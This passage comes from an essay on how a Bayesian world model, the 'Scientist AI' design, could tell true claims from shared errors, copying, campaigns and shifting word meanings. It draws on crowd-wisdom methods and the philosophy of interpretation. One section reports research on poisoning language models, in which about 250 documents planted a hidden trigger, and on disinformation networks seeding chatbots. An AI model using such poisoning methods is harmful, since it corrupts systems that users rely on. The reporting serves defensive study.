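The method also assumes that independent sources spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers, but popular misconceptions concentrate errors on particular answers. If half of all wrong answers were the same myth, two sources' agreement on it would favour copying by only 8 to 1, not 40 to 1. A method that assumed an even spread would conclude that people had copied one another when they had independently made the same natural mistake. That may do no harm for a single claim, since both kinds of agreement are weak evidence, but the method would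 also wrongly discount those people on other subjects.

### Asking people what others will say

Some remedies also ask each person to predict how other people will answer. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) uses these predictions to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Each answer scores the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, and people also score for accurate predictions.

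Suppose the utility's staff answer a confidential survey about whether they would give well nine's water to their own baby. If 30 per cent say no and the staff had predicted 15 per cent, "no" scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15), or 0.69, and "yes" scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85), or −0.19. Someone who privately thinks "no" will treat their own view as a sign that others share it, and so will expect "no" to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly therefore gives the highest expected score, even for people who believe they are in a minority, provided the others are honest too.

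*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, and the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them.

The theory assumes that everyone starts from the same prior. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that people's priors often differ a great deal in public datasets, and that the method also needs a large pool of respondents. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the scoring to language models, repeats Prelec's point that the advantage of honest answers shrinks towards zero if everybody already knows how common each answer is, or if respondents reach the same answer for different reasons. Copies of one model know much the same things about one another, so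 they may come close to meeting the first condition.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The truth serum rewards sincerity, but sincere people can share an error. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, showed that the same information can also identify the correct answer. They use the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

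Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and that 90 per cent would say yes if it were and 60 per cent would if it weren't. The majority says yes in both cases, so a majority vote can't settle the question. Suppose also that people know these two figures, start with even odds, and treat their own inclination as evidence. Someone inclined to say yes gives a probability of 0.6 that Philadelphia is the capital and predicts 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60, or 78 per cent yes votes. Someone inclined to say no predicts 66 per cent. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60 per cent say yes, but the average prediction is about 73 per cent. The correct answer, "no", is therefore more popular than people predicted.

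Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions that have different correct answers but would get identical votes and confidence levels from ideal reasoners.

They tested the method on 490 yes-or-no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting overall, with a reduction of 48 per cent for state capitals and 14 per cent for general knowledge. On the general knowledge questions, people mostly predicted that answers would split nearly evenly, which gave the method little information. The art test shows how shared knowledge can mislead a group, because everyone knows that expensive works are rare and a vote counts that fact once for each voter. An average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising a $100,000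 work as worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time.

Results for forecasts are weaker. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the method with majority voting and with the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight:

| Forecasts | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
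|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, top scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same races, top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen followers | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method's advantage over voting is small, and it disappears among football forecasters in general. The method works only if some people know the answer and also know that most others don't.

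The surprisingly popular method doesn't protect against copying. Prelec and colleagues assume that, given the true answer, each person's evidence is independent, and copying breaks that assumption. Suppose 60 per cent of residents have heard and believed a false rumour that well nine is contaminated, but residents guess that only 40 per cent have. The method then picks "contaminated", because that answer is more common than residents predicted.

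People writing on the web rarely predict how many others will agree with them, so a world model can't apply the method directly, but it can use the reasoning behind it. With an accurate estimate of how common the Philadelphia mistake is, a model could infer from 60 per cent of people saying yes that the answer is no. To make that estimate, it would have to learn from questions with known answers how often people make mistakes of this kind.

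### Paying people to predict one another

Peer prediction is also meant to encourage honesty, but each person answers only one question. The organiser already knows the prior and how answers depend on the truth, and pays each person according to how well their answer predicts someone else's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* identifies the need to know the prior as the main difference from the truth serum.

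With the Philadelphia figures, someone inclined to say yes expects a second person to say yes with probability 0.78. Suppose each person is paid the logarithm of the probability that their report implied for the other's report. Honestly reporting yes then earns slightly more on average (−0.53) than falsely reporting no (−0.56). But if everyone agreed in advance to say yes whatever they thought, each would earn ln 0.78, or −0.25, so under this payment rule collusion earns more than honesty. The payments work only among people who don't coordinate, so they don't work against an organized campaign.

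### What anchors add

Anchors get around some of these difficulties because we can test a group of sources as a whole, without knowing who copied whom. Suppose the ten sources all said "safe" about 30 wells that the laboratory later tested, and 21 of those wells were safe. We can then estimate that the sources are right about 70 per cent of the time when they all say "safe". The estimate is rough, with a typical error of about eight percentage points, but it is much better than the 0.9998 that follows from assuming independence.

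The sources' record on the tested wells applies to other wells only if they resemble the tested ones. If the laboratory tested wells only where residents had complained, the sources' record on those wells could be much worse than on the rest. A laboratory that shared instruments with one of the sources might also share that source's errors.

### If the internet said the Earth was flat

Whether a flood of flat-Earth posts would leave the model's view of the planet unchanged, as Fornasiere and colleagues claim for contextualized data, depends on how the model explains the flood as a whole:

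odds on "flat" afterwards = odds before × P(flood | flat) ÷ P(flood | round)

Suppose the internet filled with posts saying the Earth is flat, and that a false belief would spread this widely one time in a thousand. Together, the posts can't multiply the odds on a flat Earth by more than 1,000, however many there are. If satellites, flights and eclipses had already made the odds ten million to one against, they would still be at least ten thousand to one against. A model that treated a million posts as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, would multiply the odds by a number with more than 4,000 digits. To avoid this, the model has to learn that the posts have a common cause.

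The claim therefore holds for the Earth if the model can recognise a movement or a campaign. Suppose many posts call well ten unsafe. Nobody has tested the well, the prior probability that it is unsafe is 0.20, and residents would post like this half the time if the water were unsafe. If 1 per cent of safe wells attract false alarms on this scale, the probability that well ten is unsafe rises to 0.93. If 30 per cent do, it rises only to 0.29. The posts are the same in both cases, and the answer depends almost entirely on how often people raise false alarms.

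Bengio and colleagues expect true facts to prevail partly because facts constrain one another across the whole dataset, while different people can make contradictory claims. A false answer about the shape of the Earth would conflict with records of shipping, astronomy and telephone networks. The state of one well affects few other records, perhaps a few hospital admissions, so contamination explains a thousand posts about the well just as simply as a rumour does.

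### Subjects that no anchor reaches

Suppose ten medieval chronicles record that a king had his brother poisoned, and historians suspect that all ten drew on one lost text. The king may have done it, or his enemies may have started a rumour that the lost text repeated. If the chronicles are equally likely under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. Finding a hundred more chronicles based on the same text wouldn't change that.

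The convergence argument in Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover such cases, because it requires the data to become, in the limit, as informative about causes in the world as all possible observations would be. If no observation distinguishes two explanations, more data cannot favor one over the other.

A model could still learn from neighbouring subjects. If archaeologists had checked other claims on which the chronicles agreed and found 90 per cent of them true, that would be some reason to believe the chronicles about the king. But shared errors may last longest where nobody can correct them, in which case the chronicles' accuracy on checkable claims would overstate their reliability on the rest. For example, accuracy about battles, which leave graves and broken weapons, may not carry over to a secret poisoning, which may leave only gossip. Treating the two alike would then make the model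 overconfident about the questions that people can't check for themselves.

Bengio and colleagues recommend uncertainty or abstention where the data only weakly anchor the meaning of a factual statement. The same caution makes sense where the data only weakly anchor its truth. But the Predictor would have to detect such cases, and when all the text on a subject agrees, it can easily look like strong evidence.

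### Campaigns and poisoned documents

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that a pro-Kremlin network of websites called Pravda had published about 3.6 million articles in the previous year. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later in 2025 and found much less disinformation. About 5 per cent of answers repeated it, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that the problem came mainly from subjects on which reliable sources had published little. That fits the difference between the Earth and well ten, since a flood of articles does most damage where there is little other evidence. Chatbots that search the web may also have found the articles while answering, so neither test establishes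 how far the campaign affected training.

An attacker may not need many documents to corrupt a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number stayed roughly constant even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, however, and planting a false belief may take thousands of documents, as it usually did in tests by Slocum and colleagues.

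These results come from ordinary training, and nobody has published an equivalent test on contextualized data. Still, they give reason to doubt that a larger dataset will dilute bad records until they don't matter. In a Bayesian calculation, too, adding unrelated text doesn't change what a few hundred records imply about an obscure subject. It would help if the model had learned how often a sudden cluster of similar documents comes from a single author.

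### When the sources are AI models

Language models are becoming a common source of shared error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

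This limits what one can gain by asking several models and trusting the majority. It also affects the web as people publish more text written by models. Ten articles by different people on different sites may all derive from one model's answers, and each person may have reworded the result. Pairwise copy detection handles this badly because the common source isn't in the data and the articles have different wording and bylines.

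Contextualization would accurately record that each article's listed author published it, but not that a model had supplied the claim, unless the author said so or someone could detect it. A Predictor would have to consider another possible explanation for the articles' agreement, which is that several of the authors used the same model. If earlier models also wrote much of the Predictor's training text, it could make the same errors as its sources, and comparing its answers with theirs wouldn't expose them.

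## Training a model to treat a claim's truth as one cause of its being said

Training in the Scientist AI design includes considering hidden causes, such as ten authors having asked the same chatbot. The Explainer proposes possible causes for each record, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. Nobody has observed most of these causes, so the training signal has to come from how well the probabilities fit the records and one another.

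### How the Predictor and the Explainer divide the work

The Explainer is a trained model that takes a question or a record and writes a small set of statements that might help explain it. It may also propose an order among them, for example that the state of the water affected a test result, which affected what the utility printed. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to save computation, not an independent source of truth. Twenty yes-or-no causes have more than a million combinations, too many to go through for every question, so the Explainer picks out the few causes that matter most.

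The Predictor can answer a question by returning a probability directly or by averaging its answers over sets of causes that the Explainer has proposed. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct method to quick intuition and the averaging method to slow reasoning, and expect the direct method to be less consistent.

Suppose someone asks whether the town's hospital will see more stomach illness next month, and the Predictor directly answers 0.30. The Explainer proposes the state of well nine as a cause. The Predictor has already put the probability that the water is safe at 0.19, and it expects a rise in illness with probability 0.10 if the water is safe and 0.60 if it isn't. Then:

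P(rise) = 0.10 × 0.19 + 0.60 × 0.81 = 0.505

The direct answer of 0.30 conflicts with the probabilities the Predictor gives for the well. With a single cause, the system could do this sum exactly. With many causes, it would sample, drawing "safe" about 19 times in 100, and average the results. The error would typically be about 0.06 with ten samples and about 0.02 with a hundred.

### Practice where nobody has verified the facts

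The rule that the Explainer must always propose "x is true" as a possible cause of someone asserting x is meant to make up for the shortage of records in factual syntax. Under this rule, training on the utility's leaflet would go roughly like this:

1. The training process picks the record "The utility stated in its March leaflet that the water from well nine is safe".
2. The Explainer lists possible causes. It has to include "the water from well nine is safe", and it may add "closing the well would cost a great deal".
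3. The Predictor gives each cause a probability, and the process draws truth values according to those probabilities.
4. The Predictor estimates how probable the leaflet is, given those truth values.
5. The process adjusts the network to reduce a penalty for probabilities that fit the records badly or conflict with one another.

The paper doesn't fix a formula for the penalty. It requires an objective J(Q) that is zero when Q matches the ideal posterior P_n on every query, and positive otherwise. One check that such an objective might include is Bayes' rule, written without division:

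Q(safe) × Q(leaflet | safe) = Q(leaflet) × Q(safe | leaflet)

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.80 for "safe" before the leaflet, 0.98 for the leaflet if the water is safe, 0.944 for the leaflet overall, and 0.95 for "safe" after the leaflet. The left side is 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784 and the right side is 0.944 × 0.95 = 0.897, so the network incurs a penalty. Reducing it requires changing at least one of the four probabilities, two of which are for a statement in factual syntax. Next-word training on the same sentence would have adjusted only the probabilities of its words. The same penalty applies to every claim in a history book or a forum post, so the network is trained to judge factual statements even on subjects where the dataset contains no verified facts.

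Unlike correction by someone who knows the answer, this practice doesn't show the network which number is wrong. The network could remove the conflict by lowering its 0.95 to 0.83, the figure that Bayes' rule gives from the other numbers. But it could also raise its estimate of the share of safe wells from 0.80 to 0.94 and adjust the probability of the leaflet to match. Both sets of numbers are consistent, so choosing between them requires other records, such as laboratory results from the region. The ideal posterior is unique because it depends on the prior and the whole dataset, so an objective that checked only for consistency wouldn't be enough to identify it.

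### Twenty people say the same thing

The design relies on a claim's truth explaining what people say better than a list of separate motives does. Suppose twenty people say that the water from well eleven is unsafe, and nobody has tested it. If the water is unsafe and each person says so with probability 0.9, the probability that all twenty do is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If each person instead has an unrelated motive and says it with probability 0.5, the probability is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The shared cause makes the twenty statements roughly 127,000 times as probable.

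The shared-cause explanation would still be more probable even if it took somewhat more words to describe. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that halves a theory's probability for each extra bit in its description. An advantage of 127,000 to 1 would offset about 17 extra bits.

A third explanation fits the statements as well as the first. If the water is safe but people generally believe it is unsafe, and each person says it is unsafe with probability 0.9, the probability of all twenty statements is again 0.12. The table starts from assumed priors for the three explanations. Its last column adds a report that the hospital saw no rise in stomach illness, which has a probability of 0.1 if the water is unsafe and 0.8 if it is safe.

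| Explanation | Prior | All twenty say "unsafe" | After the twenty statements | After the hospital's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The water is unsafe | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| The water is safe, but people generally believe it is unsafe | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| The water is safe, and the twenty have unrelated motives | 0.75 | 0.000001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The statements nearly rule out the unrelated motives, but they leave the odds between truth and common belief at the prior 4 to 1. As with the medieval chronicles, more speakers wouldn't change those odds. The single hospital report reverses them, because the hospital's admissions depend on the water and not on what people believe about it.

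There is some reason for the prior to favour truth, because if the water is unsafe, that fact can also explain how people came to believe it, whereas a false belief needs some other source. If describing that source took five more bits, the prior probability of the false-belief explanation would be 32 times lower, other things being equal. But rumours and mistaken newspaper reports are common, and a model that had learned this would need very few bits to describe one more.

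The rule can also bias the comparison, because it requires the Explainer to propose that the claim is true but not that people generally believe it. Suppose the Explainer leaves out the common belief, and the Predictor treats the twenty speakers as having unrelated motives if the water is safe. The Predictor would then put the probability that the water is unsafe above 0.9999, instead of the 0.80 in the table.

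Fornasiere and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter if the Explainer, which they call the generator, sometimes produces misleading arguments, because a neutral estimator will judge them. This protects against bad proposals but not missing ones. The Predictor could still allow for a common belief that the Explainer hadn't proposed, but only if it had already learned how often false beliefs spread.

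Ordinary training doesn't resolve the tie either. In the controlled experiments of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), the training objective did not filter out falsehoods that were consistent with one another. The Scientist AI objective, which aims at the Bayesian posterior, is different, but it would also leave the odds at 4 to 1 if the records contained only the statements.

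*Against All Likelihood* (2026) concludes more broadly that a high likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. It proposes looking for what stays the same across contexts, and sketches a procedure that prompts a language model for several perspectives and keeps what its answers have in common. In the case of well eleven, a rumour would affect people who read the local newspaper, but contaminated water would also make passing lorry drivers ill.

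That is good advice about which records to look for, but it doesn't require giving up likelihoods. Bayes' rule already gives weight to the drivers' illness, because illness among people who never heard the rumour is more probable if the water is unsafe. Asking one model for several perspectives is less promising, since they could all contain the same common mistake.

### What the accuracy argument assumes and what it proves

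In their paper, Bengio and colleagues keep the labels "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow by deduction, and use "assumption" and "claim" for those that rest on informal argument. The main steps have the following status:

| Step | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world are central to the best explanations of the data | Assumed, with informal arguments | Enough data |
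| The Predictor doesn't confidently exclude the intended meaning of a statement | Assumed, with informal arguments | Enough contextualized data and computation |
| Training brings the Predictor to the ideal posterior on nearly all queries | Assumed | Computation without limit |
| Confident answers that the ideal posterior doesn't support become vanishingly rare | Proved from the previous step | Computation without limit |
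| On statements that the data settle, the Predictor comes to classify as an ideal reasoner with unlimited data would | Proved, given the training target and informative data | Data and computation without limit |
| The Predictor is accurate overall | Argued informally from the steps above | All of the above |

Bengio and colleagues support the first assumption by arguing that one fact can explain many people's statements, that facts constrain one another, and that states of the world usually come before people's statements in the chain of causes.

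These are good reasons to expect the model to use facts as causes, but they don't ensure that it gets a particular fact right. The paper defines factual variables as properties of the world other than communication acts, so "most residents believe the water is unsafe" counts as one. A model could satisfy the assumption by explaining all twenty statements with that belief, even if it was wrong about whether the water is safe.

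The second assumption is that the model can work out what a new statement means from parts it has learned separately. Bengio and colleagues expect that a network trained on factual syntax mostly in mathematics and code, and on kings and poison in chronicles, should be able to interpret "the king had his brother poisoned" as a statement about the world. They cite the abilities of existing language models as support, but accept that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a factual statement means what its users intend.

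Both propositions concern agreement with a Bayesian posterior. The first is about what the paper calls epistemic caution. For a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails on a query if it answers above 0.95 when the ideal posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the ideal posterior is above 0.10. The proof uses the fact that the answer and the posterior differ by more than 0.05 in any such failure. Under the convergence assumption, differences of that size become vanishingly rare as training continues, so the failures do too.

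The proof is valid, but nearly all the difficulty is in the assumption. Even when the ideal posterior is the only perfect solution to the training objective, a real network may not reach it. The result also concerns the queries that users are likely to ask, so a system with finite training can still be overconfident about rare ones. Finally, the result compares the Predictor with the posterior rather than with the truth, so a Predictor passes if it matches the posterior in giving probability 0.97 to a false claim that everyone believes.

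The second proposition covers observable statements whose truth value follows from the data. With enough data and computation, the Predictor should eventually sort them into "true", "false" and "unknown" as an ideal reasoner with unlimited data would. The proof relies on the Predictor approaching the ideal posterior as computation grows, and on the dataset becoming increasingly informative about the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most statements aren't of this kind. A statement about the state of well eleven would qualify only if the data eventually settled it.

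The paper extends the argument to uncertain matters by using statements about probabilities. Whether the water is unsafe may stay uncertain, but "the ideal posterior for 'unsafe' lies between 0.70 and 0.90" is either true or false once the dataset and prior are fixed. If the Predictor were known to be always within 0.05 of the ideal posterior, an answer of 0.80 would establish that statement. This suits a guardrail, which has to decide whether a risk is above or below a limit. But the method requires an estimate of the Predictor's error, and the paper leaves measuring the uncertainty caused by limited computation to future work.

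### Why the network starts untrained

Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to start from random weights, partly because it has to learn what factual statements mean from a large contextualized dataset. A pretrained language model has already learned from unmarked text, and may have picked up the goals of the people who wrote it. Fornasiere and colleagues add that a random network has neither intelligence nor coherent goals. Pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices, which a random network is very unlikely to make by chance.

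The safety theorem in Bengio and colleagues' paper also depends on where training starts. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by multiplying two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained networks with similar values of the training objective. The second is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Starting from a pretrained network would require a new estimate of the first quantity, and the argument that random networks seldom coordinate their errors wouldn't provide one.

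Starting from scratch means giving up the language ability of existing models. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could recover it with the same architecture, data and computing power. They turn next-word prediction into a question about a statement. For example, after the opening words "The water from well nine is", the next-word probability of "safe" is the probability of the statement that the author continued with some text beginning with "safe".

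This shows that the new format can express what an ordinary language model learns. However, training would probably need more computation for the same amount of text, because each record may require several queries about its possible causes. The Explainer also has to propose sensible causes before the Predictor can learn much from them. The paper specifies what the Explainer does, but not how it would learn to do it alongside an untrained Predictor.

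### What researchers have tried

Bengio and colleagues point to a 2022 method by Tristan Deleu and colleagues as an early implementation of this kind of training. It uses a generative flow network, a neural network that learns to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a score. The objects are diagrams of which variables cause which, and the score comes from Bayes' rule. The method works with small sets of variables in a table of data. Scientist AI would need to do something similar for statements in ordinary language about almost anything.

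*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) provides some evidence that a network trained only to predict can learn about hidden common causes when this improves its predictions. The researchers trained 45 two-layer networks of the type used in language models, each with 4,051 parameters, to predict the next symbol in artificial sequences. They generated new sequences at every step, up to 7.68 million for each model, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorizing a fixed dataset. But the sequences contained no speakers, so the experiment didn't test whether a network can tell a true claim from a common belief.

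*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests the averaging step in existing frontier language models by checking whether the probabilities they give directly agree with those obtained by averaging over a hidden variable, which the models have to infer from evidence in the prompt. These models haven't had the Scientist AI training, so the test can provide a baseline for judging whether that training improves consistency. Agreement between the two sets of probabilities wouldn't distinguish truth from common belief, since a model could give perfectly consistent answers that all assumed the common belief was true.

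Bengio and colleagues suggest testing their design by inspecting samples from the Explainer and comparing the Predictor's answers to factual questions with its answers to questions about what people said. If, across many wells with different histories, the Predictor gave about the same probability to "the water from well eleven is unsafe" and "a resident would say that the water from well eleven is unsafe", the factual syntax would probably be predicting only what people say. The researchers also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective, a test that would need less computation. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described LawZero's work on the system as under way, with separate tests of each component.

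## Why a speaker's beliefs and meanings cannot be settled separately

In the earlier calculations about leaflets, the meaning of "safe" was fixed, and only the speaker's beliefs and wants were unknown. In real text, the meaning is uncertain too. If a resident calls contaminated water "clean", she may be wrong about the water, or she may use "clean" for any water that looks clear. Her remark depends on both what she believes about the water and what she means by "clean", so the remark alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Philosophers call the task of working out beliefs and meanings together radical interpretation.

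### The linguist, Kurt and Karl

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to undetached parts of a rabbit. These are present whenever a rabbit is, so a speaker would agree to "Gavagai?" in the same situations whichever of the three the word meant.

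A translator can't confirm that a native word means "rabbit" by asking, in the native language, "Is this the same rabbit as that?" The encyclopedia entry *Quine, Willard van Orman* explains that a rival translator can take the same native sentence to ask whether two rabbit stages belong to one series. Quine accepted only people's observable dispositions as evidence of meaning, and concluded that translation is systematically indeterminate.

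Donald Davidson's paper "Radical Interpretation" (1973) added belief to the problem of interpreting a speaker. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet", and an interpreter wants evidence that he said it was raining. The interpreter may assume that Kurt holds the sentence true, but can't start from his beliefs or meanings, because those are what the interpreter is trying to find. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, explain that this is circular, since the interpreter needs the belief to get the meaning and the meaning to get the belief. Davidson proposed holding belief constant, by assuming that the speaker is mostly right, and then working out the meaning.

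Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, widened the problem by asking what fixes the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl, given every physical fact about him. Someone who knew all those facts would still need principles connecting them to Karl's mind, and Lewis listed six. For example, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and he and his neighbours should generally try to speak truthfully.

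Lewis doubted Davidson's method because it relied so heavily on speech. He thought a speaker's sentences alone might leave beliefs and meanings "severely indeterminate", even if the full problem of interpretation had a fairly definite solution. He preferred to work out the speaker's beliefs and desires from everything the speaker does, and then turn to the meaning of their words.

### A resident calls the water "clean"

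Suppose the water from well six looks clear, but the laboratory has found harmful bacteria in it. A resident who hasn't seen the result says, "The water is clean." At least two pairs of belief and meaning predict this:

- By "clean" she means free of harmful germs, and she wrongly believes that the water has none.
- By "clean" she means clear to look at, and she rightly believes that the water is clear.

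Say that nine in ten people in the town use "clean" to mean germ-free. The other figures in the table are also assumptions.

| What she does, in order | How likely if she means "germ-free" | How likely if she means "clear" | Probability that she means "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | – | 0.10 |
| Calls the water clean | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Reads the laboratory's result and still calls it clean | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
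| Boils the water before drinking it | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

After her first remark, a mistake is still the much more likely explanation. If she means "germ-free" and still calls the water clean after reading the result, she must distrust the laboratory, but then she would have little reason to boil the water. What she means by "clean" matters for a world model because a remark about how water looks is almost no evidence about bacteria.

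Some other pairs of readings fit exactly the same observations. A neighbour calls the water from well one "clean" and drinks it. On the ordinary reading, she means that it is uncontaminated, believes that it is, and wants to stay well. On a reversed reading, she means that it is contaminated, believes that it is, and wants to fall ill.

Suppose a speaker is 90 per cent sure that the water is clean, and values drinking clean water at 1 and contaminated water at −1. The expected value of drinking is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.8. On the reversed reading, she is 90 per cent sure that the water is contaminated, and values drinking contaminated water at 1 and clean water at −1. The expected value is again 0.8, so both readings predict the same choices. Asking her whether she wants to be ill does not settle which is right, because an interpreter who favours the reversed reading can translate her "no"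 as "yes".

Testing the well again wouldn't help, because the two readings agree about the water and differ only about her.

### The principle of charity

Hardly anyone would take the reversed reading seriously, and the principle of charity is an attempt to explain why. In its crude form, which Lewis quotes from Davidson, the principle is that an interpreter should look for a theory that finds the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into coherence, which concerns how a speaker's beliefs fit together, and correspondence, which concerns how they fit the world. The reversed reading gives the neighbour a false belief and a wish to be ill, so it fails badly by this standard. Charity plays the same role here as the assumption that most sources do better than chance, which ruled out the reversed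 solution when three sources judged a thousand wells.

For the resident at well six, crude charity favours the meaning "clear" as soon as she speaks, because that makes her right, although with these figures a mistake is more than five times as likely as that meaning. Lewis proposed a version of charity that allows for the speaker's circumstances. A single method of learning from evidence should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from the speaker's evidence to roughly the speaker's beliefs. A single set of basic values should likewise lead to roughly our desires in our circumstances and roughly the speaker's in theirs. Someone who has seen only that the water is clear could reasonably think it germ-free, so a mistake is a plausible explanation at first. Once she has read the laboratory's result, an unusual meaning explains her statement better than a mistake does.

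Critics can object that charity imposes the interpreter's opinions on the speaker. Lewis replied that an interpreter could hardly do better by relying on opinions he doesn't hold. This is a good defence of the method, but the resulting interpretation can still be wrong. An interpreter who believed that the Earth was flat would be tempted to translate a foreign sailor's remarks to fit that belief.

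Charity may also need to be relaxed for people whose upbringing has changed how they reason or what they value. Lewis allowed for this by requiring only an approximate match. He also accepted that his principles may conflict, so that different compromises between them yield different interpretations. A single false remark is less of a problem. Malpas (1988), in *The Nature of Interpretative Charity*, ties charity to holism, the idea that one interprets a sentence only together with many others. An interpretation can therefore leave a speaker wrong about well six if it makes good sense of the rest of what they say.

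### Putnam's permutation argument

Knowing which sentences are true doesn't determine what each word refers to. Hilary Putnam showed this with his permutation argument, which changes what the names refer to and reinterprets the other words so that every sentence keeps its truth value.

Suppose a town has three wells, and wells one and two are safe but well three is not. In the shifted scheme, "well one" refers to well two, "well two" to well three, and "well three" to well one. "Is safe" applies to a well if the water in the previous well is safe, counting well three as the one before well one.

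| Sentence | What the shifted scheme makes it claim | Truth value in both schemes |
|---|---|---|
| "Well one is safe" | The well before well two is safe | True |
| "Well two is safe" | The well before well three is safe | True |
| "Well three is safe" | The well before well one is safe | False |

If someone poisoned well one tomorrow, the first sentence would become false in both schemes. If every other word is adjusted in the same way, each sentence about the wells has the same truth value in both schemes, whatever happens to the wells. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* gives a version in which "cat" applies to cherries.

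Putnam meant the absurd result that we might be talking about cherries to count against metaphysical realism, here the view that words correspond to a world wholly independent of our ways of describing it. His own answer, quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, was "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can".

Lewis proposed a different solution, which van Fraassen describes in *Putnam's Paradox* (1997). It divides classes of things into natural and arbitrary ones, and words refer to natural classes where possible. This favours interpreting a word as "safe" over interpreting it as "next after a safe well". A preference for simple theories has a similar effect, but which theories count as simple depends on the language they are written in.

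The permutation doesn't change the probabilities that a model gives to whole statements. For example, "Well three is safe" is true in exactly the same circumstances under both schemes, so its probability is the same.

### Goals and degrees of rationality

People's behaviour depends on their goals and on how well they pursue them, and an observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the behaviour doesn't determine both. They use three terms:

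- A reward function R scores each action in each situation.
- A policy π gives the agent's action in every situation.
- A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and so contains all the agent's rationality and biases.

The observer knows π completely and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π. Such a pair exists for every R, because one can define a planner p that produces π for any input.

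Suppose the utility's staff always call contaminated wells safe. All of these explanations fit:

- They want residents to go on buying the water, and they choose their words well.
- They want residents to stop buying it, and they always choose the worst words for the purpose.
- They want nothing in particular and say "safe" out of habit.

More observation doesn't help, because the observer already knows what the staff would do in every situation. The rational speech act model has the same symmetry, because its speaker's choices depend only on the product of the consistency α and the utility U. For example, α = 3 and U = 1 give the same product as α = −3 and U = −1.

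One might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a program for a fitting pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a few more instructions.
2. From the policy, a few more instructions produce a degenerate pair, such as the planner that always outputs π together with a reward of zero.
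3. So no fitting pair can have a much shorter program than the degenerate one.

Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions. Describing the staff as wanting to sell water and doing it well is therefore about as simple as describing them as wanting the opposite and always blundering.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the explanation a sensible person would choose is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The results assume a reasonable programming language, in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could design a language that gave the sensible explanation the shortest program, but they would have to know that explanation first.

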